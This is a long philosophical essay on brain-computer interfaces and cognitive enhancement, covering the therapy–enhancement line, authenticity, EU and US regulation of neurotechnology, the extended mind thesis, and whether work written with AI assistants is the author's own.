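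Silvers's criticism undermines the assumption that the best response to an impairment is to bring the person up to the norm and stop, though it doesn't challenge the difference between an impaired memory and a normal one. If Helen's glasses could also name every bird in the park, it would be senseless to switch that feature off because most 80-year-olds can't name them all, but an insurer might still refuse to pay extra for it.

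Vold and Hernández-Orallo think that if such devices became common, people would probably have to abandon the idea of a "normal person" defined only by what the brain can do. That would help Dana, whose diagram would no longer count against her. But it could harm people who can't afford the glasses or don't want them, because others might start to see an ordinary memory as a deficit.

### Does illness excuse inauthenticity?

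Few people would accuse Helen of living inauthentically, which might suggest that a therapeutic purpose answers the authenticity objection, and sometimes it does. Suppose a cheerful man becomes depressed at 40 and an antidepressant restores his old mood. On the true-self account, the drug has returned him to himself, and his friends can confirm it. On the self-creation account, it has given him back the energy to pursue what he values. Both answers rely on his life before he fell ill.

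Some of Kramer's patients had been depressed since early in life and had no period without depression to return to. Their diagnosis gave them a good reason to take the drug, but they could not tell from it whether the new confidence was their own.

Anorexia is a harder case, because Pugh and colleagues allow that a patient's wish to be thin may be authentic. Brain stimulation that removed the wish would be therapy by almost any definition, but on their account it might also take away something authentic. Her doctors may still be right to treat her, because she could die. The justification would be that her survival outweighs the loss of authenticity, not that nothing authentic was lost.

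Enhancements can also leave a person's authenticity intact. Imagine reading glasses with a small display that gives directions and translates menus. The lenses correct ageing eyes, and the display does something human vision has never done. Hardly anyone would say that the wearer is no longer herself, or that she didn't really choose her lunch. The display doesn't affect her temperament or values. It gives her facts she can check, and she can take it off with the glasses. If it started suggesting affectionate things to say to her husband, the authenticity objection would apply, even though the lenses would still correct her eyesight as before.

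A diagnosis doesn't answer the complaint about achievement either. In Vold and Hernández-Orallo's example, Helen's ten-year-old grandson, Lewis, has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A device monitors his movements, speech and gaze, and uses game-like scoring to encourage him to concentrate. His school lets him use it in exams, and his classmates envy him. The disorder gives the school a reason to allow the device, since an exam should measure what Lewis has learned and his wandering attention was hiding it.

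Suppose a classmate without ADHD borrows Lewis's device and gains as many marks as he did. If his answers are his own work because he knew the material and the device only kept him on task, then hers are her own work too. If the device had supplied the answers, having ADHD would not make them his. The diagnosis helps settle who may use the device in the exam, but not who deserves credit for the answers.

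Examples are easy to find for every combination of purpose and authenticity:

| | Authenticity seldom in doubt | Authenticity often in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A cochlear implant for someone who lost their hearing at 60 | An antidepressant for someone depressed since childhood |
| Enhancement | Directions in the lens of a pair of reading glasses | A drug that reconciles the suburban accountant to his life |

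Whether a device treats or enhances does not by itself determine whether the result is authentic. There are still two reasons to expect fewer authenticity problems with therapy. Illness often takes away a self that the patient remembers, so a treatment is more likely than an enhancement to have an earlier self to restore. Illness can also distort judgement, which makes a wish that the patient endorses while ill weaker evidence of what they really value. Each reason applies only if it holds for the particular patient.

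Gordon and Seth think brain-computer interfaces for enhancement raise far more complex ethical problems than current medical devices do. Yet several of the problems they list depend more on what a device can do than on why someone has it. One is "brainjacking", in which an intruder accesses a user's neural data. A paralysed patient's implant is as vulnerable to this as a healthy person's, and the patient may be less able to do without the device.

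### What people object to

Surveys can show whether the public separates the two questions. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin published four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. Every drug was an enhancement, so the line between therapy and enhancement can't explain the difference.

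When an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they were, rather than as enhancing them, interest in changing a fundamental trait rose and the preference for less fundamental changes disappeared. The slogan appealed to the true-self account but gave no evidence that the drug would reveal an existing self. This is a reason to be cautious when a patient or customer first feels that a product has made them more themselves.

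In a 2019 study, John Medaglia and colleagues asked 894 people how willing they would be to use non-invasive brain stimulation to repair or enhance particular mental abilities. Respondents were more willing to repair other people than themselves, and their willingness was related to how morally acceptable they found each use. So people may approve of a repair without wanting it for themselves.

The most direct recent comparison is *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Volkswagen and Chemnitz University of Technology. They randomly gave 1,142 people in Germany one of 12 descriptions of a futuristic wearable BCI. The descriptions varied in which ability the device affected (eyesight, control of the hands or concentration) and whether it was meant to restore a lost ability, maintain an average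 one, raise it above average or extend it beyond that. Participants rated how fair, morally right and socially acceptable the device was, and whether they would use it.

As expected, people gave restoration more moral approval than the other purposes. They approved less of devices for concentration than of devices for eyesight or the hands. Both effects were fairly small, at 0.17 on a standardized scale where 0 means no relationship. The average moral rating across all descriptions was 5.00 out of 7, so people leaned towards approval even though three-quarters of the descriptions did not involve restoration.

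In a second experiment, 1,201 people watched an animation of a stressful drive in which the driver wore a BCI that supported concentration. Some had to imagine that they were physically and mentally fit, and others that they had a physical or intellectual disability. Moral approval was higher for the disabled driver, but the effect was only about half as large, at 0.09. The scenario did not specify the disability, and a concentration aid would not treat paralysed legs, for example, so some participants may have been responding to the person rather than to any treatment. Wehrle and colleagues suggest that stereotypes of disabled people as warm but less competent could explain the result, though they did not test this.

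In both experiments, differences in moral approval statistically accounted for most of the differences in willingness to use the device. But participants gave both ratings in the same survey, so the results can't establish that approval caused willingness. The moral scale measured fairness and acceptability, not authenticity. For authenticity, Wehrle and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged users of cognitive devices less favourably than users of sensory or motor ones. Together with Riis's studies, this research suggests that people's doubts about authenticity are about which part of a person a device affects. Whether the device repairs that part seems to be a separate consideration.

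### How regulators use the line

Regulators have to classify devices before philosophers agree, and the European Union and the United States use the line in nearly opposite ways.

The EU is stricter with enhancement than with treatment. Its device law covers equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the maker claims no medical purpose. In July 2022 six member states asked the European Commission to move these non-medical stimulators from class I to class III, the highest risk class, and the Commission did so that December. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* describes the complaints that followed. Several critics objected that the same equipment would be in a lower class if sold for medical use.

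This looks odd, since a current through the skull is no more dangerous when the wearer is healthy. The Commission defended it on the grounds that people can use non-medical products without a health professional, and that the law allows such products at most a low risk. A patient may accept a risk in return for relief from an illness that a healthy customer doesn't have. This argument from risks and benefits is also the best support philosophers have given for the line between treatment and enhancement.

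The Commission's evidence was weaker than its argument. Only five of its sources concerned brain stimulation, and most of those dated from 2013 or 2014, according to the complainant. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had not checked whether they reflected the latest research. Specialists, including Antal (2025) in *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence*, also criticized them. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission then agreed to ask its scientific committee on health and environmental risks for an opinion before deciding whether to act.

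According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*, the committee's preliminary view is that strong evidence shows the main non-invasive techniques are safe under professional supervision, but there is little information about non-medical use. The committee was also concerned about people stimulating their brains at home with do-it-yourself devices. Comments closed on 2 February 2026, with the class III rule still in force. The Commission has also proposed a wider revision of EU device law, which a European Parliament committee has approved with changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

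In the United States, a product marketed as an enhancement can avoid scrutiny that it would face if marketed as a treatment. Under its non-binding policy *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products for general wellness. Makers may claim that these products improve concentration, problem-solving, decision-making, learning capacity or the flow of "qi" energy. The policy does not cover claims to restore a function that disease has impaired. The FDA adds that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

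The policy covers only low-risk products. It excludes all implants, and it lists a neurostimulator claimed to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk. American and European regulators would therefore both look closely at a memory stimulator for healthy people. They differ more over how much a device's purpose matters when the device is physically harmless. The wellness policy would not cover Helen's glasses if their maker advertised them as restoring abilities lost to Alzheimer's disease, but it might cover identical glasses advertised to Leila as an aid to decision-making.

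Companies have an incentive to choose their claims accordingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developers of even the most exotic enhancement can nearly always find a therapeutic use to justify research and approval, after which healthy people may obtain the product "off-label". The EU limits one version of this strategy. Under the EU Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Annex XVI Products* (2023), a product with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet both sets of requirements, and the stricter prevails.

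International and Chinese guidance also recommends more caution outside medicine. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They advised against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warned employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. China's 2024 ethics guidelines for BCI research allow some exploration of non-medical uses, such as regulating attention or memory, if it is strictly regulated and the benefits are clear.

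None of these rules classifies a device by whether its user remains authentic. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want EU law to protect "identity integrity" and to distinguish explicitly between therapeutic and enhancing techniques. Lawmakers could adopt both proposals, but they should not use the distinction to decide whose identity is protected. A law that guarded identity only against enhancement would not protect a patient whose stimulator successfully treated a disease but changed their personality.

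## Can a machine be part of its user's mind?

Anyone who drafts a law to protect people's identity or mental integrity has to decide where a person's mind ends. According to *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, most proposals for a right to mental integrity seem to assume that the mind ends at the brain, although philosophers still disagree. Critics of machine-augmented intelligence usually assume it too. Someone who insists that the calculator priced the 47 crates and Leila didn't treats the calculator as separate from her mind, but if it were part of her mind, the sum might be hers.

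Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the body can be literal parts of a mind. They listed their names "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

### A Tetris button and a notebook

In the game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position it. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. If the implant's rotation is part of the player's thinking, they see no good reason to exclude the button's, since only the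 location of the computation differs.

Philosophers call the general rule behind this argument the parity principle. If part of the world does something that we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers give the example of long multiplication with pen and paper. The person and the object must affect each other and jointly control what the person does. Removing the object must also make the person less capable, much as removing part of the brain would.

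Clark and Chalmers use the story of Inga and Otto to answer someone who accepts all this about thinking but still holds that beliefs are in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and goes.

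Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If we said instead that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, we would have to mention the notebook whenever we explained anything he did. They consider this as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

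They pick out four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

1. Availability: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. Easy access: he can get the information directly and without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he finds there as soon as he reads it.
4. Past endorsement: the information is there because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

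Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. The other three, which philosophers often call the "trust and glue" conditions, exclude from Otto's mind a guidebook that he opens once. In 1998 they also excluded the internet for most people, though that may have changed.

Brief interruptions in access don't matter, since Inga still has her beliefs when she is asleep and can't consult her memory. An unusual kind of access doesn't matter either. In the *Terminator* films, the robot's memories appear as text before his eyes, and Clark and Chalmers still count them as memories. On this view, Helen, whose glasses display her grandson's name, may believe that he is called Lewis even before the name appears.

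### A cause of thinking or a part of it

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers mistake a cause of thinking for a part of it. A mathematician's pencil moves in step with her reasoning and may help her reason better, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. Otto's notebook could likewise affect his thinking constantly without being part of it.

Defenders of the thesis reply that the entry counts as a belief because of what it does for Otto. The connection allows it to do that, but they never claimed that the connection alone makes it a belief. A single brain cell doesn't know any addresses, yet it can be part of a system that does. This answers the charge that the thesis rests on a simple confusion, but the two sides still have to agree on what a thing must do to count as part of a mind.

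Adams and Aizawa say that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. The marks "53rd Street" mean something only because people agree on how to use them, whereas Inga's memory presumably needs no such agreement. But conventional symbols also occur in the head. Dana, who makes decisions with a Venn diagram, could picture it with her eyes shut, and the overlap between the circles would still get its meaning from convention. O'Regan argues in a doctoral thesis that the debate has stagnated because even requiring non-conventional meaning can't settle whether the notebook is part of the mind or only helps it.

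The parity principle doesn't settle this either, because a critic can reverse it and argue that since looking something up in a notebook isn't remembering, looking it up in a tiny notebook inside the head wouldn't be remembering. To choose between the two versions, we would already need a view about whether minds can extend beyond the head.

Another worry is that the thesis makes minds too large. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. They share one notebook and trust each other's entries as much as their own. If the notebook is part of each brother's mind, their minds overlap, and neither has special access to the beliefs they share. Clark and Chalmers accept that something like this can happen in a very interdependent couple. They even suggest that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals.

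Gertler grants that the notebook is as much a part of Otto's mind as the memories stored in his brain. But she concludes that neither is part of it in the strict sense, which includes only what is currently going on in his mind. This view excludes the notebook and the waiter. Few critics of calculators would want to accept it, though, because it also excludes from a mathematician's mind a theorem that she learned 20 years ago and isn't thinking about.

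A less drastic objection comes from supporters of "embedded" cognition who, according to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, agree that thinking depends on tools but deny that the tools are ever literally parts of a mind. They can describe everything Otto does with his notebook and explain why losing it would be a disaster for him.

### An implant that does arithmetic

Coin and Dubljević apply the extended mind thesis to the device in Leila's fifth multiplication, which they call a "mathBCI". They think ethicists had a good philosophical basis for trusting implants more than smart drugs, and their case for this goes roughly as follows:

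1. A mathBCI does calculations that its user's brain can't do and gives her the results. It doesn't change the brain's chemistry or help it to learn, as a drug might.
2. She trusts the results automatically, as people with sensory implants trust what they perceive. Someone who hears a fire siren through a cochlear implant believes there is a siren, and someone who sees a bear through a visual implant believes there is a bear.
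3. By Clark and Chalmers's standards, a device that someone relies on in this way can be part of the system with which they think.
4. The device's calculations are therefore part of the user's own thinking.
5. The mathematical knowledge she gains from it, and what she does with that knowledge, are therefore authentic knowledge and achievement.

On this description, Leila's implant is more like her calculator than like her pill.

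The Tetris implant is a much better model for such a device than Otto's notebook, because it carries out a process and doesn't have to store a belief. The notebook stores facts Otto has already accepted, whereas nobody may have multiplied 47 by 86 before Leila asks. If she counted as believing the answer just because the chip could supply it, she would already believe the product of every pair of numbers the chip can handle. Clark and Chalmers also think that a calculator, implanted or not, could be part of the basic equipment of a person's mind if it is always available. Anyone who accepts their thesis therefore has good reason to accept the third step.

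The fourth step is less secure, because Coin and Dubljević also describe the mathBCI as "external" to the mind, like a cochlear implant. They may only mean that it is separate from the brain's tissue, but they go on to compare it with other sources of information about the world, which suggests a different argument. People can know things from reliable sources that are not part of them, such as a thermometer or a well-informed friend, so Leila could learn from a device outside her mind that the crates cost 4,042 dollars. That argument supports her claim to know the price, but not a claim to have achieved anything in arithmetic, since she could learn the price the same way from a friend.

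### In the mind, but whose?

Clark and Chalmers quote a 1992 science fiction novel by Maureen McHugh in which a man called Zhang has just connected his mind to a computer system. When he wonders what time it is, 10:52 pops up. He used to know which thoughts were his and which came from the system, but now he asks, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

The extended mind thesis implies that the system may now be part of Zhang, which won't reassure him. But a thought can be in someone's mind without being theirs in every sense that matters. A new mother may have a sudden image of dropping her baby and be horrified by it. The image is in her mind, but it doesn't express anything she wants or believes. Solomon's self-doubt also occurred in his own brain, but it seemed completely alien to him.

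Gertler gives an example that applies more directly to devices. An evil demon controls what a woman called Elsa believes. He never sleeps, so he is always available. His messages need no decoding, and she can't help accepting them. She once gave him permission, when she mistook him for a virtuous creature and wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs. The demon therefore meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. Yet if Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon is controlling her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself.

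Gertler uses Elsa to argue that, under these conditions, too many things count as part of the mind. A defender could reply that the demon has become part of Elsa's mind. But then the beliefs he gives her would be products of her own mind, and hardly anyone would call them authentic. Either way, Coin and Dubljević need a further argument to get from the fourth step to the fifth.

Something like the demon's case could happen with a real device. Suppose the company that made Leila's implant sends out an overnight update that makes it recommend wholesalers too, and she wakes up convinced that she should switch to one of them. The thought comes as smoothly as 4,042 did, and she trusts it as much. But she asked for the multiplication, the answer serves her own purpose, and she can check it on paper. None of this is true of her conviction about the wholesaler, although both came from the same chip.

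The 2017 chapter *Cognitive extension, enhancement, and the phenomenology of thinking* draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl to explain what else might be missing. Thinking is something people do, and one conscious thought leads to another in a distinctive way. When Leila multiplies in her head, she can see how each step leads to the answer. The implant gives her the answer without those steps. On this account, her mental life could become poorer even if the chip were part of her mind. The chapter recommends designing such devices conservatively, but doesn't reject cognitive enhancement altogether.

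A tool doesn't have to be part of the mind for the work to be one's own. If a mathematician covers 30 sheets of paper while working out a proof, the proof is hers whether the paper was part of her mind or only useful to it. Supporters of embedded cognition can credit her as fully as Clark and Chalmers can. The extended mind thesis therefore removes one reason for denying that a result is the person's own, namely that some of the work happened outside her skull. Critics who care about understanding, control or effort don't need that reason.

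### A right answer without understanding

In the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with an instruction book. People outside post messages in Chinese through a slot. He looks up the characters, copies out the reply the book prescribes and posts it back. They think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer understands language if it produces the right output. Nyholm replaces the book with a program like ChatGPT and asks whether the program would enhance the man's mind.

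A common reply to Searle is that the man and the book together understand Chinese, even though the man alone doesn't. This resembles the extended mind thesis, which also treats a person and an object as one system. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the messages meant.

If Searle is right, implanting a calculator can't by itself make anyone understand multiplication. Some of his opponents think that memorizing the book would create a second mind in the man, one that understands Chinese. This wouldn't help Leila much either, since the understanding would belong to a second mind in her head and not to her.

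However, people know plenty of mathematics that they don't understand. Many adults can do long multiplication but can't explain why it works. Most people who know that pi is irrational have never seen a proof. If knowing a mathematical fact required understanding why it is true, nearly everyone would lack such knowledge, with or without an implant.

A better test is whether the person has any reason to trust the answer. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know about the device and has never wondered why the thoughts come to him. Lehrer held that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though he is always right. Leila has more reason to trust her implant's answers, because she knows what it is for and can compare its results with a calculator's. Coin and Dubljević seem to have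 something like this in mind when they write that the device would still have limits and that other people could confirm its results.

The comparison with hearing therefore works well for knowledge of particular facts. If Leila can know through one implant that there is a siren, she can know through another that the crates cost 4,042 dollars. The comparison works less well for mathematical ability. Hearing a siren doesn't involve working anything out, so the cochlear implant doesn't take over any work that its user was supposed to do herself. People also usually need months of practice to make sense of the signals from a cochlear implant, while the mathBCI delivers a finished answer.

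Suppose a fault makes the mathBCI return 40,420. Someone who understands multiplication can round the figures to 50 and 90, get 4,500, and see that the answer is about ten times too big. Someone with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers that such a device might treat, could accept the wrong answer just as readily as the right one. When the device works, both of them know the price. But only the person who can catch the error has much claim to be good at arithmetic, and she can catch it because of what she knew before the implant.

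Coin and Dubljević are probably right that a mathBCI could give its user real knowledge. Their claim that the result is her achievement is weaker, since the chip would have done the same for almost anyone.

### Does it have to be implanted?

Gordon and Seth think that brain-computer interfaces for enhancement could offer an immediacy and directness that notebooks and phones lack, and they count this as a substantial difference, at least in principle. Clark and Chalmers would not decide whether a device is part of the mind by the speed of its connection alone. They imagine a woman named Lucy, whose brain has only a poor link to her memory. She recalls things less efficiently, but she clearly still has beliefs.

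Speed may also affect how easily Leila can catch errors. Having to take out her phone and read the answer gives her a moment to notice that something looks wrong. She has less opportunity to doubt an answer that simply comes to mind. A closer connection could therefore strengthen the case that the device is part of her mind while weakening her control over what she believes.

People's intuitions about what is "external" also conflict. Ethicists have mostly been suspicious of drugs, not implants, but Gordon discusses a suggestion by Hannah Maslen and colleagues that only abilities from "unnatural, external" means of enhancement, if any, are not truly a person's own. Gordon takes this to apply to advanced brain-computer interfaces but not to drugs. People can classify an implant either way because it is inside the body but is also an artificial object that someone else made.

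Neil Levy has argued for what philosophers call the ethical parity thesis: if the mind isn't confined to the skull, whether an intervention acts on the brain or on the person's surroundings no longer seems important in itself. According to *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, Andrew Fenton and Sheri Alpert soon applied similar ideas to people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. They proposed treating these patients' brain-computer interfaces as part of their extended minds.

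Parity between brain implants and external devices is plausible for authenticity, since the same wrong advice is no more the user's own when it comes from a chip than when it comes from a phone. Parity is much less plausible for safety, because an implant can cause bleeding in the brain and the user can't put it down like a notebook.

*Consent in flux* lists four signs that a device has become more than a tool: reliable connection to the nervous system, dependence on the device, using it without noticing it, and users' reports that they act directly through it. Only the first favours an implant over an external device. A skilled typist also depends on her keyboard, stops noticing it and feels that she is simply writing.

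*From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* notes that some theorists think people make a technology part of their thinking by handling it with their bodies. By that standard, a keyboard or a pencil qualifies more easily than a chip that works unnoticed.

### Assistants that people have to check

In late 2026, an AI assistant on a phone meets the conditions of availability and easy access about as well as Otto's notebook does. Automatic endorsement is the harder condition to meet. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that Otto doesn't check the facts in his notebook, whereas people ought to check what a language model tells them. They cite 2024 research in which models mostly reported 80% to 100% confidence, whether or not they were right. They conclude that people who use such a model well are consulting it rather than extending their minds with it.

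The extended mind thesis's condition of automatic endorsement is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend AI-assisted work with the thesis. Suppose two lawyers ask an assistant for precedents. One reads every case before citing it, while the other pastes the list straight into her brief. Only the careless lawyer meets the condition. If the assistant's being part of her mind made the work her own, she would have a better claim to her brief than the careful lawyer has to hers.

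A defender of the thesis could reply that Clark and Chalmers never required blind trust. Inga believes her memory by default, but she may look up the address if she has a long way to travel. Trust can also vary with the task. A shopkeeper might reasonably accept an assistant's addition without checking it but still check its answers about tax law, so the assistant could be part of her mind for sums and an outside adviser on tax. As assistants become more accurate, people will be able to accept more of their answers without checking.

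As software becomes more capable, its independence also becomes a bigger problem for the extended mind thesis. Even supporters doubt that the thesis covers very independent software, and Nyholm reports that Chalmers himself raised this doubt about ChatGPT in a talk. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there. An assistant that can work on a task for hours with little supervision is much less like that notebook than the ChatGPT of 2023 was.

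If a waiter or a spouse can be part of someone's mind, as Clark and Chalmers allow, then independence alone can't rule a machine out. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell's good memory for them. Perhaps she did store some of his beliefs, but it would still be odd to praise his memory for names.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a chatbot can itself have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy", which answers questions as Andy Clark would. When someone asks a question, an app searches 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages and adds them to the question before a language model answers. The model seems to use the publications as Otto uses his notebook. Without them, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name.

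They considered two difficulties and decided that Digital Andy doesn't qualify. When instructed to impersonate Clark, the model answered some questions well even without the publications, so it must already have learned some of the material in training. Otto presumably has no such backup. The app also determines when to search, whereas Otto opens the notebook himself.

Smart and colleagues raise this last point about a machine, but it applies to people too. An assistant is like the notebook in this respect if it answers when Leila asks, but not if it interrupts her with advice or acts before she has thought about the matter. In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) consider homes and classrooms full of smart devices that learn about people and adjust things in the background. Nobody consults these devices, and White and colleagues find that the conditions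 of trust and glue describe them badly.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) want to go beyond the thesis. In *Position*, they argue that we should regard AI as part of the self, because it shapes what people notice and how they see their choices before they begin to deliberate. To measure how closely a person and an AI system have joined, they suggest using the mutual information between the person's decisions and the system's, which is roughly how well we could predict one from the other. But this measure would be very high for the man who placed AlphaGo's stones, and for Elsa and her demon. Gutoreva and colleagues recognize the danger of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflection. They want people and AI systems to constrain each other, with people keeping responsibility for goals and values.

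### AI extenders

In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed a concept that avoids the problem of automatic endorsement. They define a cognitive extender as something physical or virtual outside the person that is connected to them in a way that improves their thinking, and whose benefit disappears when it is absent. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. As Margondai and colleagues note, the user doesn't have to endorse its output automatically, so the lawyer who reads every case can have an AI extender.

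The user does have to stay involved. Nyholm reports that Vold contrasts a fully automated self-driving car, which needs little from its passenger, with apps that make recommendations in response to continuous input. The same assistant can be used in either way. Leila might ask it to compare three wholesalers, reject one because she knows he delivers late, and have it recalculate the costs for the other two. The assistant is then extending her own thinking about what to buy. If she tells it to restock the shop and goes home, she has delegated the decision, even if the software and the order are the same.

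This account fits careful use of an assistant far better than Otto's conditions do, and it explains why Leila seems to have more of a claim to the first decision than to the second. But it is also easier to satisfy, so satisfying it proves less. The assistant can count as an extender whether Leila's own contribution is large or small, as long as she stays involved. To find out how much she contributed, we would still have to ask what she knew, what she decided and whether she could have spotted a mistake.

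AI extenders also carry risks that notebooks don't, because they adapt to their users and can do much more. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that people may lose the ability that the device extends, and their worries about dependence and manipulation apply here as they did to Helen's glasses. A company could change Leila's decisions without touching her brain by changing how her assistant ranks wholesalers. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they were right, a law on mental integrity that covered only implants would leave her unprotected.

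## Is what someone writes with an AI assistant their own work?

Suppose Leila forgets to deliver the drinks for a regular customer's wedding. She asks her AI assistant for a letter of apology, adds the customer's name, signs it and posts it. The customer is touched until she learns how Leila produced it. She might then complain that Leila didn't write the letter, or that Leila can't have meant it. Leila could admit that she didn't write it and still say that she meant it.

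### Four ways to own a letter

People who ask whether a text is someone's own work may have any of four things in mind:

1. Causing: how much of the wording and the ideas came from the person.
2. Choosing: whether the person decided that the text should say this, and could have made it say something else.
3. Answerability: whether others may hold the person to what the text says, and blame them if it is wrong.
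4. Expression: whether the text conveys what the person thinks or feels.

Even without software, writing a text, expressing oneself in it and answering for it don't always go together. Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, interviewed 19 professional writers about authenticity. One had ghostwritten articles without caring about the subjects, and regarded this work as inauthentic. That writer had chosen the words without expressing much. A president who reads out a speechwriter's text may have written hardly any of it, but has to answer for it and may mean every sentence.

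The table shows what Leila could claim for her letter after four common uses of an assistant.

| Use | Causing | Choosing | Answerability | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting her spelling | Nearly everything | Yes | Yes | As much as without help |
| Revising her draft | The ideas and some of the wording | Yes, if she reads the changes | Yes | Yes, if the changes keep her meaning |
| Choosing among suggestions | Little of the wording | Yes, within what the software offers | Yes | If one of them says what she wanted to say |
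| Publishing an answer to one prompt | Only the request | Only whether to publish it | Yes | Only if she has read it and it fits what she thinks |

Nyholm once asked ChatGPT what Martin Heidegger would think about the ethics of AI, and got a short essay that he thought was better than anything he could have written on the spot. If he had published it under his name, readers could have held him to its claims, even though he had contributed almost nothing to it. Answerability is the same in every row because people take it on by presenting a text to others, whoever composed it.

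### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, tested similar uses. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the others. Participants could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from three options, and had to accept the last unchanged. They then marked who each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI".

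Participants felt much less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they had written themselves. Editing a generated text gave them a greater sense of control than choosing one or simply accepting one, but it didn't reliably increase their sense of ownership. Most still signed the AI postcards, and for each one only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't feel that they own a generated text but don't publicly credit the AI either.

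This may sometimes be dishonest, but a signature can simply mean that the person stands by the text, and the scale probably measured mainly how much participants felt they had caused it. One participant described the AI as "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and 17 of the 30 thought that labelling such texts should not be compulsory. Participants could consistently say that the AI wrote the postcard and that it was theirs to sign. However, a reader may take the signature as a claim to have written it.

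People also credit the AI more readily when a form lists it as an option. In the first study, participants had to type an author's name into an empty box. In a second study, in December 2022, 96 people picked from a menu that included "AI", and 71 credited it. The same people also published a text they believed a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written, and 79 credited a human for that one. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people exploit software more readily than they exploit other people. That may be true, but the gap is only eight people, which is too small to produce the very large test statistic they report for it.

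The task also left participants with little to express, because the trip was invented and no real friend would receive the postcard. Someone who feels detached from a generated postcard about an invented holiday in New York might feel differently about a generated letter to her sister.

### Whose essay was it?

Essays at least let people argue for something they believe. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine and other websites but no language model, and one had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate 20-minute sessions, on questions such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

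After each session, interviewers asked how much of the essay was the participant's own. The abstract reports that ownership was lowest in the ChatGPT group. The interview results that Kosmyna and colleagues give for each session are less tidy. These are the numbers who claimed full ownership:

| Session | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
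| 3 | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 (after the swap) | 5 of 9 | No group | 8 of 9 |

In the first session, more ChatGPT users than search-engine users said the essay was entirely theirs. But three ChatGPT users said none of it was, which nobody in the other groups did. The ChatGPT users had used the program in very different ways. One took help with grammar and said that "everything else came from the brain", while others had ChatGPT supply a structure or whole passages. In the third session, two-thirds of the group still claimed full ownership, although by then, according to the paper's summary, they were mostly copying and pasting.

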